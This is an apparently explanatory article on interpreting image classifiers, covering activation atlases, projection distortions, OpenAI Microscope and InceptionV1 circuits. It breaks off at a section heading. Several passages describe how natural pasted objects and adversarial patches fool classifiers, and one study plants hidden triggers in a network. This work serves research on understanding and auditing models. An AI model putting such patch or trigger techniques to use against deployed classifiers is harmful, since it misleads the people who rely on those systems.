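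A variant of the activation atlas compares two classes. The horizontal position of each vector is the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE determines only the vertical position. Horizontal distance therefore has a definite meaning, unlike on an ordinary atlas. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", clear tubes appear on the snorkel side. Something round and metallic appears on the scuba diver side, and it turned out to involve a detector for steam locomotives.

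### What the method leaves out

An atlas shows only the kinds of activations present in its sample. Carter and colleagues used the training images because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognize, but a detector for something rare in ImageNet may still not be visible in the atlas. Sample size seems to be less of a problem, since 100,000 activations were often enough.

Atlases also hide how units combine. Any activation vector is a mixture of a few hundred units, and two vectors can share some units and differ in the rest, but each vector has only one location on the map. A vector that combines fur with snow must go near other fur, near other snow, or somewhere in between, so the reader can't see all of its connections. For the same reason, an atlas is little help in thinking about combinations that were not in the sample. A reader who finds an interesting cell also can't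 tell from the picture which units produced it.

Positions in one atlas do not correspond to positions in another, so the same concept can appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two adjacent layers. The problem is worse between models, and Carter and colleagues wrote that it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks. Partly for this reason, they considered atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve a model step by step.

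UMAP and t-SNE can give different maps, as can two settings of the same algorithm. Large grid cells may average away an important feature, as wide bars do in a histogram. Some published atlases therefore use smaller cells as the reader zooms in.

Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering methods as alternatives to the grid, but found the resulting images "subjectively worse and less interpretable". Clusters also have no arrangement on a plane, so a reader couldn't zoom or move from one to its neighbours. k-means does have an advantage, because it groups the vectors in the original space and represents each group by an average that is close to the vectors in it. A grid on a flattened layout doesn't guarantee this.

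This was an informal judgement of synthetic images, and k-means may be worth reconsidering. Hamblin and colleagues grouped InceptionV1's activation vectors into 1,000 clusters per layer and tested 48 people on some of them. After seeing six photographs that strongly matched a cluster, participants were good at picking another match from nine photographs. This held for early, middle and late layers. The clusters can therefore be meaningful to people even if their synthetic images are disappointing.

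### Can a reader trust the distances?

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that one can't always infer from a t-SNE map how strongly the data are clustered. The main reason is that adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance doesn't change the similarities given by the formula above. It multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so t-SNE has the same solutions.

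For example, suppose squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 4 between them, so points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes these 101 and 104, and the ratio of the distances falls from 2 to about 1.01. The clusters have almost disappeared, yet t-SNE can draw them just as clearly. Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all others, and found in practice that distant outliers often end up inside ordinary clusters.

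The proof is about t-SNE, while the full-layer atlases use UMAP. But *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* reports that both methods can exaggerate differences between clusters and show trajectories that don't exist in the data. The "peninsulas" in the later blocks may therefore look more distinct than the activations are, and the paths from beach to cliff need to be checked in the original space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret distances between clusters even when the method doesn't preserve them.

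Researchers dispute how much useful structure the projection preserves, mainly in biology, where they use the same algorithms to map cells by gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the projection. The average dissimilarity between the two lists was above 0.7, equivalent to sharing fewer than about 14 of the 30 neighbours. The projection also poorly preserved the ranking of which cell types were closest to each other, with correlations of 0.4 or less. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploration.

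Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that preserving exact neighbours and distances is the wrong test for many purposes. They too found that t-SNE and UMAP recovered fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours. But a cell's neighbours on the map were of the same type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for a simple linear projection. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these in the original data.

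The reply seems more relevant to an atlas than the criticism, because the vectors in a grid cell need to be of roughly the same kind but not exact nearest neighbours. If image activations behave like gene activity, which is uncertain, the individual pictures and their immediate surroundings should be fairly reliable, and the overall layout much less so. Repeating the layout is one practical test. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) proposes making many projections, some from slightly perturbed data, to separate stable patterns from those that appear by chance in a single run.

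### Later atlases

Hamblin and colleagues adapted the method to a single unit, to find out what prevents it from firing. They looked for "tense" photographs, which contain strong evidence both for and against the unit firing. The photographs with the most negative response are not very informative, because the network sets every negative response to zero.

Their attribution atlas starts with 100,000 ImageNet training images. For each image, a program computes how much every activation in the preceding layer contributes to the unit's response. It keeps the 10,000 images with the largest attributions overall, lays out their attribution vectors with UMAP, averages them on a grid and optimizes an image for each cell. The optimization target ignores whether a contribution was positive or negative, so evidence of both kinds appears in the same picture. The colour of the border shows how strongly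 the picture activates the unit. For unit 3b:9, a conventional synthetic image suggests that smooth, low-frequency patterns inhibit the unit. The atlas suggests that this inhibition matters when such patterns occur together with something that excites the unit, and that it keeps the response moderate.

The method is less reliable in deep layers, where Hamblin and colleagues found photographs that ranked among the 100 with the largest attributions for at least 15 of 20 sampled units. If a network stores more features than it has units, the features overlap, and one salient object can excite and inhibit many unrelated units. A tense region may then be a side effect of this overlap.

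*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) maps learned directions instead of activation vectors. It studies DINOv2, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can use information from all of them to process each one. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, here at most about eight out of 32,000. Their interactive map has one point per direction, so it needs no averaging over a grid, and it shows which directions matter for tasks such as classification or depth estimation. The directions important for a task formed visible groups. Since UMAP preserves only local geometry, Fel and colleagues also measured similarity in the original space, where the 100 most important directions for each task were more alike than random ones.

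Work on language models has addressed two of the atlas's other weaknesses. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, supplement UMAP with a graph. Their program covers the data with small balls in the original space, draws a node for each ball, and connects two nodes if their balls share points. In one example, two features related to music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space. The UMAP view distorted their closeness, but the graph kept them in one node. To compare models, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) learns one numbered set of features from several models together, then freezes it and fits only a translation from those features to each new model's activations. A feature number therefore refers to the same entry for every model, and whatever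 the shared features can't reconstruct remains as a residual.

The closest recent counterpart to the 2019 atlas is in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, where Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. They took one summary vector per image from layer 14 of 24, because earlier layers mostly encoded simple features and later ones gave fragmented maps. They used t-SNE with grids of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells, and replaced the original objective with the squared distance between the activations and the target. This objective penalizes differences in length as well as direction. For the target (3, 4), the activations (6, 8) have an error of 25, although they point in the same direction.

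Four pathologists then independently named the tissue or cancer type in each atlas cell. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For nine tissue types, kappa was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas cells and 0.31 on images optimized for a class logit. On cancer atlases, it ranged from 0.82 for a few broad groups to 0.11 for the finest distinctions among eleven types.

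The pathologists also agreed less about real images of the cancers that are hard to tell apart, and Gustav and colleagues conclude that the overlap on the maps reflects real similarity between the diseases rather than a fault of the visualization. The lower agreement supports their conclusion, but t-SNE and averaging could also blur fine distinctions, and the researchers leave tests with other starting images and optimization settings to future work. Kappa also measures only whether the pathologists gave a picture the same name. They could all agree and still be wrong about what the network will do with a new image.

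## Could people predict a model's mistakes from an atlas?

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues tested whether people could predict InceptionV1's mistakes. They used atlases to guess which objects would mislead the network, pasted pictures of those objects into photographs, and checked whether the network switched to the class they had predicted.

### From a comparison of two classes to a pasted object

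In an atlas that compares two classes, most cells near the left and right edges show what one would expect of the class on that side. The interesting cells show something that doesn't belong to that class, and the cell's label can help identify it.

The round metallic thing on the "scuba diver" side of the comparison with "snorkel" was such a cell. Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was probably using its steam locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. When they pasted something resembling the cell's picture into a photograph labelled "snorkel", the network's answer changed to "scuba diver".

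The comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained a cell that seemed to combine a baseball's red stitching with a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. In the last block, mixed5b, the same detector supported many kinds of ball, especially "baseball". When Carter and colleagues added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark", and it changed to "baseball" when they enlarged the ball.

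Simple arithmetic explains this order. Let $z_s$ and $z_t$ be the logits of the source class (whale) and the target class (shark) in the original photograph, and let $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_t$ be the changes that the pasted object causes. The target overtakes the source when

$$\Delta_t - \Delta_s > z_s - z_t$$

It must also stay ahead of every other class. With invented numbers:

| Photograph | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
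|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| With a small baseball | 9.5 | 11 | 8 |
| With a large baseball | 8 | 14 | 18 |

The atlas roughly shows the left side of the inequality, because its horizontal axis is an estimated difference in support. It doesn't show the right side, which is the gap in a particular photograph. That gap varies between photographs, so adding the same baseball can change the model's classification of one whale photograph but not another.

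In the third comparison, between "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the wok side, in cells that strongly supported "carbonara". Pasting noodles next to a frying pan lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores of their source classes. Carter and colleagues noted that the noodle cells were closer to the middle of the map, so a weaker effect made sense. They gave this explanation after seeing the result, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

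### Shared form and correlation in the data

The baseball and the noodles reveal different faults. A baseball's stitching looks somewhat like a shark's teeth, and one detector responds to both. Carter and colleagues called such detectors "multi-use" features because they react to very different concepts that look similar. This can happen even if no training photo shows a shark with a baseball. If baseballs never appear near whales in the training data, sharing a detector doesn't hurt the network's performance during training.

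Noodles don't look like a wok, but Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. If so, the network learned a real pattern in its photographs that is useless for telling the pans themselves apart. When it announced the atlases, OpenAI considered this the more interesting case because noodles are correlated with the right answer but don't cause it. It compared the error to problems of fairness and bias, where a model may also rely on something merely correlated with the answer.

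The distinction matters for repairs. Adding photographs of frying pans with noodles should weaken the second error, but it wouldn't separate stitching from teeth.

### Ten patches on a thousand photographs

One altered photograph is weak evidence, so Carter and colleagues ran a larger test. For each comparison, they applied ten sample patches, including the one described above, to 1,000 ImageNet training images of the source class. The patches changed the model's classification to the target class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate was about 1 in 2 when they used the most effective patch size and the best of the four corners.

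They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise covering the same area. This is a reasonable control for the possibility that a patch changes the answer just by covering the whale. An unrelated object, such as an orange or a clock, would be a stricter control, because the network might react to any distinct object in a way it doesn't react to noise.

Success rates varied widely around the averages. According to OpenAI, noodles fooled the model 45% of the time, while some patches that exploited a shared detector fooled it up to 93% of the time. Noodles were therefore about average over many photographs, despite their modest effect in the worked example.

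The 1 in 2 figure comes from taking the best of several attempts, which raises any success rate, including that of noise. But four corners are only a few of the possible positions. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes a search that places ten patches at every second pixel position, in three sizes, on 50,000 images. A search that thorough would probably find better positions for the baseball too.

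The test used a single model and photographs from its training set. The network may have been unusually confident about these photographs, which would make its classifications harder to change, but new photographs would have better tested whether the finding generalizes. More importantly, Carter and colleagues chose the comparisons. They said that many comparisons reveal no such patches, and that pasting in an object that matches a picture in an atlas doesn't always work. The 2 in 5 is the success rate of promising guesses, so it doesn't show how often an arbitrary atlas cell leads to a correct prediction.

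There are better ways to fool a network than using an atlas. A program can optimize the pixels of a small sticker until it changes the network's answer on nearly any photograph, and Carter and colleagues acknowledged that such adversarial patches are "far more effective". They also expected another method to be better for finding natural patches systematically. They valued their own patches because people had designed them from an understanding of the model, and because the atlas had revealed the weakness before anyone knew to look for it.

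### Why a correct guess is evidence

An atlas comes from observation, and both its averages and its attribution estimates can mislead. Pasting a baseball onto a photograph is an experiment. It changes only the area the ball covers, so any change in the model's answer is an effect of the patch.

The prediction was also specific, involving one class out of 1,000 and an object that few people would have suggested from looking at whales and sharks. If the picture of stitching and teeth had been a meaningless product of the optimization, a real baseball would be unlikely to push the network towards "great white shark". An optimized adversarial patch, even a reliable one, can't provide this kind of evidence by itself, because people can make one without understanding the network.

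A successful patch doesn't prove the whole explanation, though, because the baseball might also affect the shark logit through detectors other than the one in the atlas. To find out, a researcher has to change the network's internal activations. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports an experiment of this kind with a classifier trained on images containing misleading text. The classifier was 69.9% accurate on images without such text and 58.8% accurate on a test set designed to exploit it. Switching off the responsible units, which were found using automatically written descriptions, improved accuracy by 4.9 points. The units therefore contributed to the error but accounted for less than half of the drop in accuracy.

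### Predictions from descriptions of single units

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made similar predictions from individual units, without synthetic images. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. A program described each unit with a logical formula built from labels people had given to parts of images. It looked for the formula whose labelled areas best overlapped the places where the unit fired most strongly.

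One unit that contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole" had the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which suggests that making the water blue should weaken that answer. When Mu and Andreas tried this, the prediction changed to "grotto", both in the original network and in several others. Another unit supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in some of the networks. Mu and Andreas concluded that the water error probably reflects a bias in the training data, which all the networks shared, and that the igloo error was peculiar to one model. Testing several networks is therefore a practical way to tell a correlation in the data from a quirk of one network's detectors.

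Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. If the picture was too small, the prediction usually didn't change. Otherwise the igloo example worked quite reliably, while one meant to change the prediction from street to fire escape was less reliable.

Their descriptions were far from complete. Using formulas of up to ten terms instead of single labels raised the average overlap from 0.059 to only 0.099, where 1 is a perfect match. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. Mu and Andreas warned against treating a formula as causal proof that the model encodes a concept, or the lack of one as proof that it doesn't.

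### Letting a program look for the objects

Finding a useful object in an atlas depends on someone noticing an odd cell. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) instead started with optimized patches, which they made with an image generator so that the patches contained recognizable shapes rather than noise. Patches that made the classifier ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. The circles might not have caused the mistake, since the pixels could also hide a pattern that people overlook. To test this, the researchers chose a natural object with similar circles, a traffic light. In one example, adding it to a photograph changed the network's classification from a bee with 55% confidence to a fly with 97% confidence.

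Casper and colleagues allowed up to ten natural pictures for most of the predictions and displayed the six most affected photographs out of 50, so the examples show what is possible rather than typical. They also compared their method with an atlas-inspired one that optimized pictures of each class separately. The fly pictures gave little hint of traffic lights. They suggested that their method has an advantage because it looks for features that produce a fly when a bee is already present. The comparison is only weak evidence against atlases, because it omits the central step of a class atlas, which is to plot the difference in attribution between two classes.

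Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the choice of objects in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program compared optimized patches with 265,457 natural images by their activations in the network's second-to-last layer. It kept the most similar images, excluded any that the network already placed in or near the target class, and tested the rest by pasting them onto photographs.

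They first tried to reproduce all nine successful ImageNet cases they knew of, three of which came from the activation atlas. The program found working natural patches for all nine, and in most cases these resembled the objects people had chosen. This is good evidence that the atlas cases did not depend on a lucky choice of picture.

The program then searched 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes and selected ten natural images for each. Of these 50,000 images, 6.9% changed the answer to the target class at least half of the time. The researchers also tested pieces cut from photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of these did the same. An unexpected object was therefore about two thirds as likely to work as a piece of the target class. These percentages aren't comparable with the atlas's 2 in 5, because that figure counts altered photographs rather than successful patches.

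The method mostly failed for unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to get ten kinds of clothing classified as ten traffic-related objects, and only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half of the time, while optimized patches usually did. A natural object probably can't add enough support to close a large gap between two logits, which fits the inequality above. The atlas's success with whales and sharks, or with two kinds of diving equipment, is therefore weak evidence about more distant classes.

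Their results also included both faults from the atlas. Cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, which the researchers attributed to bias in the data. Black and white birds made it predict "killer whale", presumably because it represents the birds' and whales' patterns in the same way.

### Can other people find an error that someone has planted?

In all of these studies, the researchers judged their own explanations. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) instead planted 12 errors in a network, so they knew the right answers. For example, they relabelled training photographs containing a fork as "cicada". They then showed synthetic images or natural patches from nine methods to 1,000 participants, who had to choose the trigger, such as the fork, from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

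No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time. Pictures of internal units that strongly supported the target class were less useful than pictures of the class's own output. Casper and colleagues thought this was because several units together usually detect a trigger, and because many of the pictures showed irrelevant features. The first reason is also the original argument for mapping combinations of units, but the study did not include an atlas. Planted errors tend to be strong associations, so natural errors may be harder to find.

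### Newer tests

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used descriptions of units in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to generate scenes meant to fool it. They looked for words that shared units with the wrong class, then had an image generator combine these with the correct object. Generating the whole scene avoids the unnatural border of a pasted picture. For four pairs of classes, between 5 and 8 of every 100 images fooled the model, and for dogs mistaken for deer, about 23 did. With randomly chosen units, the number was about 1 or lower. The predictions usually failed, but they were clearly better than chance.

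Newer systems automate the guessing too. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an agent around a language model to guess which features a vision model relies on. The agent tests each guess by generating images of the same object with and without the feature, and revises the guess if the scores don't differ enough. For a teddy bear detector, it first proposed "educational settings" and then found that the highest scores came from images of a child interacting with the bear. The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with known, artificially added dependencies, and its performance improved with revision. In existing models, it found that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These correlations are similar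 to the noodle example, and the agent found them without a map of the network's activations.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies the same idea to models that explain their answers in words. A program edits the feature the model gave as its reason, then checks whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly.

Such edits share a weakness with the pasted baseball. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that networks behave unpredictably on images unlike their training data, so an unrealistic edit may produce an adversarial example instead of an explanation. A whale with a baseball in the corner is unrealistic. The objection is weaker when the result matches a specific prediction made in advance and holds across many photographs, but it is a good reason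 to prefer realistic scenes where possible.

Other researchers intervene on the concepts inside the network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses learned directions to form hypotheses about vision models, then tests them by changing those directions. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) train small classifiers to detect concepts such as "red" and "octagonal" in a network's hidden layers. A program then searches for tiny pixel changes that break a rule linking the concepts to the answer, such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign". The search can find an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although the small classifiers no longer detect an octagon. Retraining on such images removed unwanted associations better than standard adversarial training did. However, a person has to supply the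 rule, so someone would need to have the suspicion about stitching and teeth before the method could check it.

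## What did OpenAI Microscope hold, and how was it used?

OpenAI opened the Microscope website on 14 April 2020, with pictures for every layer and unit it considered significant in a small set of vision models. Readers could therefore start from a particular unit. An activation atlas can lead readers to suspect that one detector responds to both a baseball's stitching and a shark's teeth, but it doesn't show which unit to look up.

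### Which models it covered

The announcement gives the number of models as eight in its first sentence and nine further down, and the press repeated both numbers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* gives nine, and Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) gives eight. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) gives eight in its own text and nine in a quotation from the site.

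Microscope probably held eight models. These reports name four of them: AlexNet (which won the ImageNet contest in 2012), a second AlexNet trained on photographs of places, InceptionV1, and ResNet v2. The other four were most likely VGG19, Inception v3, Inception v4, and a copy of InceptionV1 trained on photographs of places.

Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov added CLIP to Microscope in 2021, according to the author notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). The version was RN50x4, a larger relative of ResNet-50. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the site for their own study of CLIP's units. An undated article about the interface counts 13 models in all, but it confuses vision models with language models, so I wouldn't put much weight on that count.

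### How to find a unit

Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* quotes the site's definitions of its two basic concepts. A "location" is the place in a model where the user points the microscope, and a "technique" is the lens. Each model appeared as a graph whose nodes were layers and whose edges showed how data flowed between them. Each node contained hundreds of units. Most techniques worked on either nodes or units but not both, so a user could see a feature visualization of a unit but not of its node.

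The edges connected whole layers, so a user could see that 4b feeds into 4c, but not which units of 4b matter to a given unit of 4c.

Units in InceptionV1 have short addresses, such as 4c:447, but other networks have different naming schemes. In the notebook for Lucid, the code library behind Microscope's images, one layer of Inception v4 is named "InceptionV4/InceptionV4/Mixed_6b/concat".

The unit number is only a label. If someone swapped two units in the same branch of a block, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network would give exactly the same answers. Nothing in training therefore favours putting a car detector at 447, and a second copy of InceptionV1, trained from a different random start, would almost certainly have something else there. The number is useful only to someone who knows which exact copy of the network it refers to. OpenAI joked about having to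 ask which of the five versions of InceptionV1 a colleague meant, and linking to a Microscope page made the version clear.

### What the four views could show

Each unit had a **feature visualization**, a synthetic image made by the optimization described earlier. The image shows something that makes the unit fire strongly, but not how often similar things appear in photographs. *Curve Detectors*, an article on one family of units in InceptionV1, calls reading these images "a bit of a skill".

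**DeepDream** is an older technique, which Google released in 2015. In its usual form it changes an image so as to increase the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer:

$$\sum_{x,y,k} a_{x,y,k}^2$$

The derivative of $a^2$ is $2a$, so the program pushes each activation up in proportion to its current strength. A unit firing at 3 gets three times the push of a unit firing at 1. Patterns that the layer detects only faintly in the starting image grow until they are obvious, which gives a quick impression of what the layer responds to. A user couldn't tell from the picture which unit was responsible for an eye or a bit of fur, and a different starting image could have brought out different patterns.

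**Dataset examples** were the pieces of training images that activated a unit most strongly. They could reveal a trigger missing from the synthetic image, but they left out moderate responses, which matter even for a straightforward unit. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1's curve detectors fire strongly for good curves in the right orientation and moderately for imperfect or slightly rotated ones. Someone who saw only the top examples would think these units were more selective than they are.

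**Synthetic tuning curves** came from neuroscience. The experimenter draws artificial images that differ in one respect, such as the angle of a curve, and plots the unit's response to each. Suppose a unit responds with 0.2 at 0 degrees, 1.5 at 30, 6 at 60 and 1.4 at 90. It responds most strongly near 60 degrees, and the plot also shows how quickly the response falls away on either side, which neither kind of picture can show. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves and families of units, and say this made their work much stronger.

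The method depends on researchers choosing the right family of test images. Angles and curvatures are easy to vary, but testing a unit that detects dog snouts would require something like a 3D model of a dog. A curve detector that also responds to bicycle bells would pass any test made only of curves.

### What it saved its users

Anyone could make the pictures in Microscope with Lucid. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) prints the code, in which the user loads InceptionV1 and requests the unit "mixed4a_pre_relu:476" in a single line. The "pre_relu" means that the program optimizes the unit's summed input before the network replaces negative values with zero. The image starts as noise, which may not activate the unit. If the program optimized the value after that replacement, both the value and its gradient could then be zero, leaving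 no indication of how to change the image.

Making such a picture takes minutes, and OpenAI's first stated reason for building the site was to cut the wait to seconds. Exploring a network involves looking up many units. A researcher who wants to know what feeds a certain unit may have 20 candidates to inspect. At two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes, and most people would stop after the first few. OpenAI credits the faster lookups with its discovery of high-low frequency detectors, a kind of unit that nobody had been looking for.

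The second reason was the links, which let a researcher at another institution go from a published claim to the unit in question, check whether the pictures fitted the claim, and then look at neighbouring units. This is a modest check, but much more than a paper with three hand-picked images allows.

The third was access. Research of this kind needs little computing power by the standards of machine learning, but OpenAI estimated that visualizing networks systematically could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. That is plausible, since making one image for each of InceptionV1's 5,808 units would take about 97 hours at one minute per image, and the site's models had hundreds of thousands of neurons in total, according to site text quoted by The Next Web. The collection had millions of images, according to VentureBeat, and others could reuse them under a Creative Commons licence.

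OpenAI mainly hoped that Microscope would support the Circuits collaboration, an open project to reverse-engineer networks by studying units and their connections. Outsiders used the site too. Readers of *CLIP enrichment circuits*, a project on how units of CLIP combine their inputs, can click any unit in its diagrams to open it in Microscope. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) cites the site's list of models. In about October 2021, a beginner on an AI safety course wrote *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*. The writer mentions Microscope as the place to look at results, then decides to build the method from scratch. I take this as a sign that the site had become a standard reference, although a few mentions can't show how many people used it.

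### Checking a claim about a car detector

The announcement gives the example claim that unit 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). A sceptical colleague could start checking this claim by looking at the Microscope pages for those units.

1. Open 4c:447. The synthetic image should contain recognizable parts of cars, and the dataset examples should be cars. Any other vehicles, or anything that isn't a vehicle, would count against the label.
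2. Open 4b:373 and 4b:237 and do the same for wheels and windows. If 4b:373 also turned out to like dinner plates, "circle detector" might be a better name.
3. Look at the arrangement in the image for 4c:447. Olah and colleagues report that this unit looks for wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top.

This takes a couple of minutes. If all three units pass, the colleague has good reason to think they fire strongly for cars, wheels and windows. It would still be unclear how 4c:447 responds to cars in general, because a unit that fires only for cars viewed from the side would also show ten good photographs of cars.

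The pages can't show that the car detector is "built from" the wheel detector. Cars have wheels, so both detectors will fire on the same photographs whether or not one feeds the other. Other units among the 512 in block 4b may also respond to wheels. The colleague needs the weights to find out which of them 4c:447 uses.

Counting from zero, numbers 384 to 447 of block 4c belong to the branch that looks at 5 by 5 patches, so 447 is its last unit. Each unit of 4b can therefore influence it at 25 positions, which makes 12,800 connections from the whole block. They aren't stored as such, because the branch first compresses the 4b units into a smaller set of intermediate channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the two steps together. If $u_r$ is the weight from a 4b unit to intermediate channel $r$, and $v_{i,j,r}$ the weight from there to 4c:447 at position $(i, j)$, the combined weight is

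$$w_{i,j} = \sum_r v_{i,j,r}\, u_r$$

They note that this ignores one step, in which the intermediate channels replace negative values with zero. Suppose a wheel unit feeds one such channel with weight 2, a window unit feeds it with weight −1, and the channel feeds the car unit with weight 0.5. The combined weights are 1 for wheels and −0.5 for windows. With a wheel activation of 1 and a window activation of 3, the predicted contribution to the car unit is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But the channel actually receives 2 − 3 = −1, outputs zero and contributes nothing. The combined weights are therefore a good guide to how the units are connected, but less reliable for predicting how they affect each other on a particular photograph.

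If the claim is right, the 25 weights from 4b:373 should be positive in the lower rows and those from 4b:237 positive in the upper rows. It is important to look at the whole grid because the mean can hide this pattern. *CLIP enrichment circuits* summarizes each connection by a magnitude and a mean, and the mean shows roughly whether one unit excites or inhibits another. But a grid with 1 in the bottom two rows, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the top two has a mean of zero, even though the position of the wheel matters a great deal.

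Microscope didn't have these grids. Olah and colleagues published them on separate "weight explorer" pages. Their article links to the pages for the three units in the claim and for a fourth, 4b:491, so they seem to have considered at least one more input worth showing. For the first five layers, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* lets readers click on a unit to see its 50 strongest connections to the previous layer and its 50 strongest to the next, partly so that those worried about cherry-picking can check.

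Weights still don't show how much the car unit depends on the wheel unit. A large weight does little if the earlier unit rarely fires, and other wheel detectors might make up for its loss. The direct test is to set the 25 weights from 4b:373 to zero, run photographs of cars through the network, and see how far the response of 4c:447 falls. For Olah and colleagues, the main attraction of such small claims is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do.

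Turning the photographs upside down is an easier test. A wheel looks much the same either way up, so 4b:373 should still fire, but at the top of the car instead of the bottom. If 4c:447 responded as strongly as before, that would be evidence against the idea that it responds to wheels below and windows above. A weaker response would be harder to interpret, because the window detector may not respond to upside-down windows.

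*Zoom In* has seven tests for its curve detectors, and a catalogue can supply evidence for only some of them. Two use feature visualizations and dataset examples, both of which Microscope provided. Two more measure responses to drawn curves and to rotated photographs, which Microscope's tuning curves partly covered. The remaining three need the weights, because they examine how earlier units produce the detector, how later units use it, and whether a person can write working replacement weights by hand.

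### A few model organisms

OpenAI called its models "model organisms", after the few species, such as fruit flies, that biologists study in great detail. Studying the same few models lets researchers build on each other's results. Once somebody has established what unit 4b:373 does, the next person can use that result when studying 4c:447, which wouldn't work if they had picked different networks. Another reason to focus on a few models was the labour of preparing them. In text from the site quoted by The Next Web, OpenAI cited "many model idiosyncrasies" and acknowledged that making everything work smoothly was harder than one would expect.

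Users could compare models that shared an architecture or a training set. AlexNet and the version of it trained on places have the same architecture, so a detector that appears in only one of them probably depends partly on the training photographs. AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2 have different architectures but were all trained on ImageNet, so a detector found in all three can't be the result of one architecture alone. Users had to match detectors by eye because unit numbers don't correspond between models.

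Whether any of this applies to other networks depends on whether similar features and circuits form in different models, a hypothesis Olah and colleagues call universality. When Microscope opened, they described their evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, and a couple of such low-level features in models trained on places. They did not know whether these cases were typical. Biologists can learn about other animals from fruit flies partly because the animals share ancestry, whereas two separately trained networks share only their data and some design choices.

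The drawback of concentrating on a few models was that they were old. At the launch, InceptionV1 was almost six years old and AlexNet almost eight. Olah's group had chosen InceptionV1 partly because its units were unusually easy to name. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

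## What did browsing InceptionV1 unit by unit find?

People have browsed InceptionV1 more thoroughly than any other model from this period. Chris Olah set out to think at least briefly about each of its units, and this project grew into his group's 2020 survey, which sorts the units of the first five layers into families. Most of the survey's labels are untested hypotheses based on looking at each unit's pictures. The group later tested its labels for two families, high-low frequency detectors and curve detectors.

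### Sorting 1,056 units

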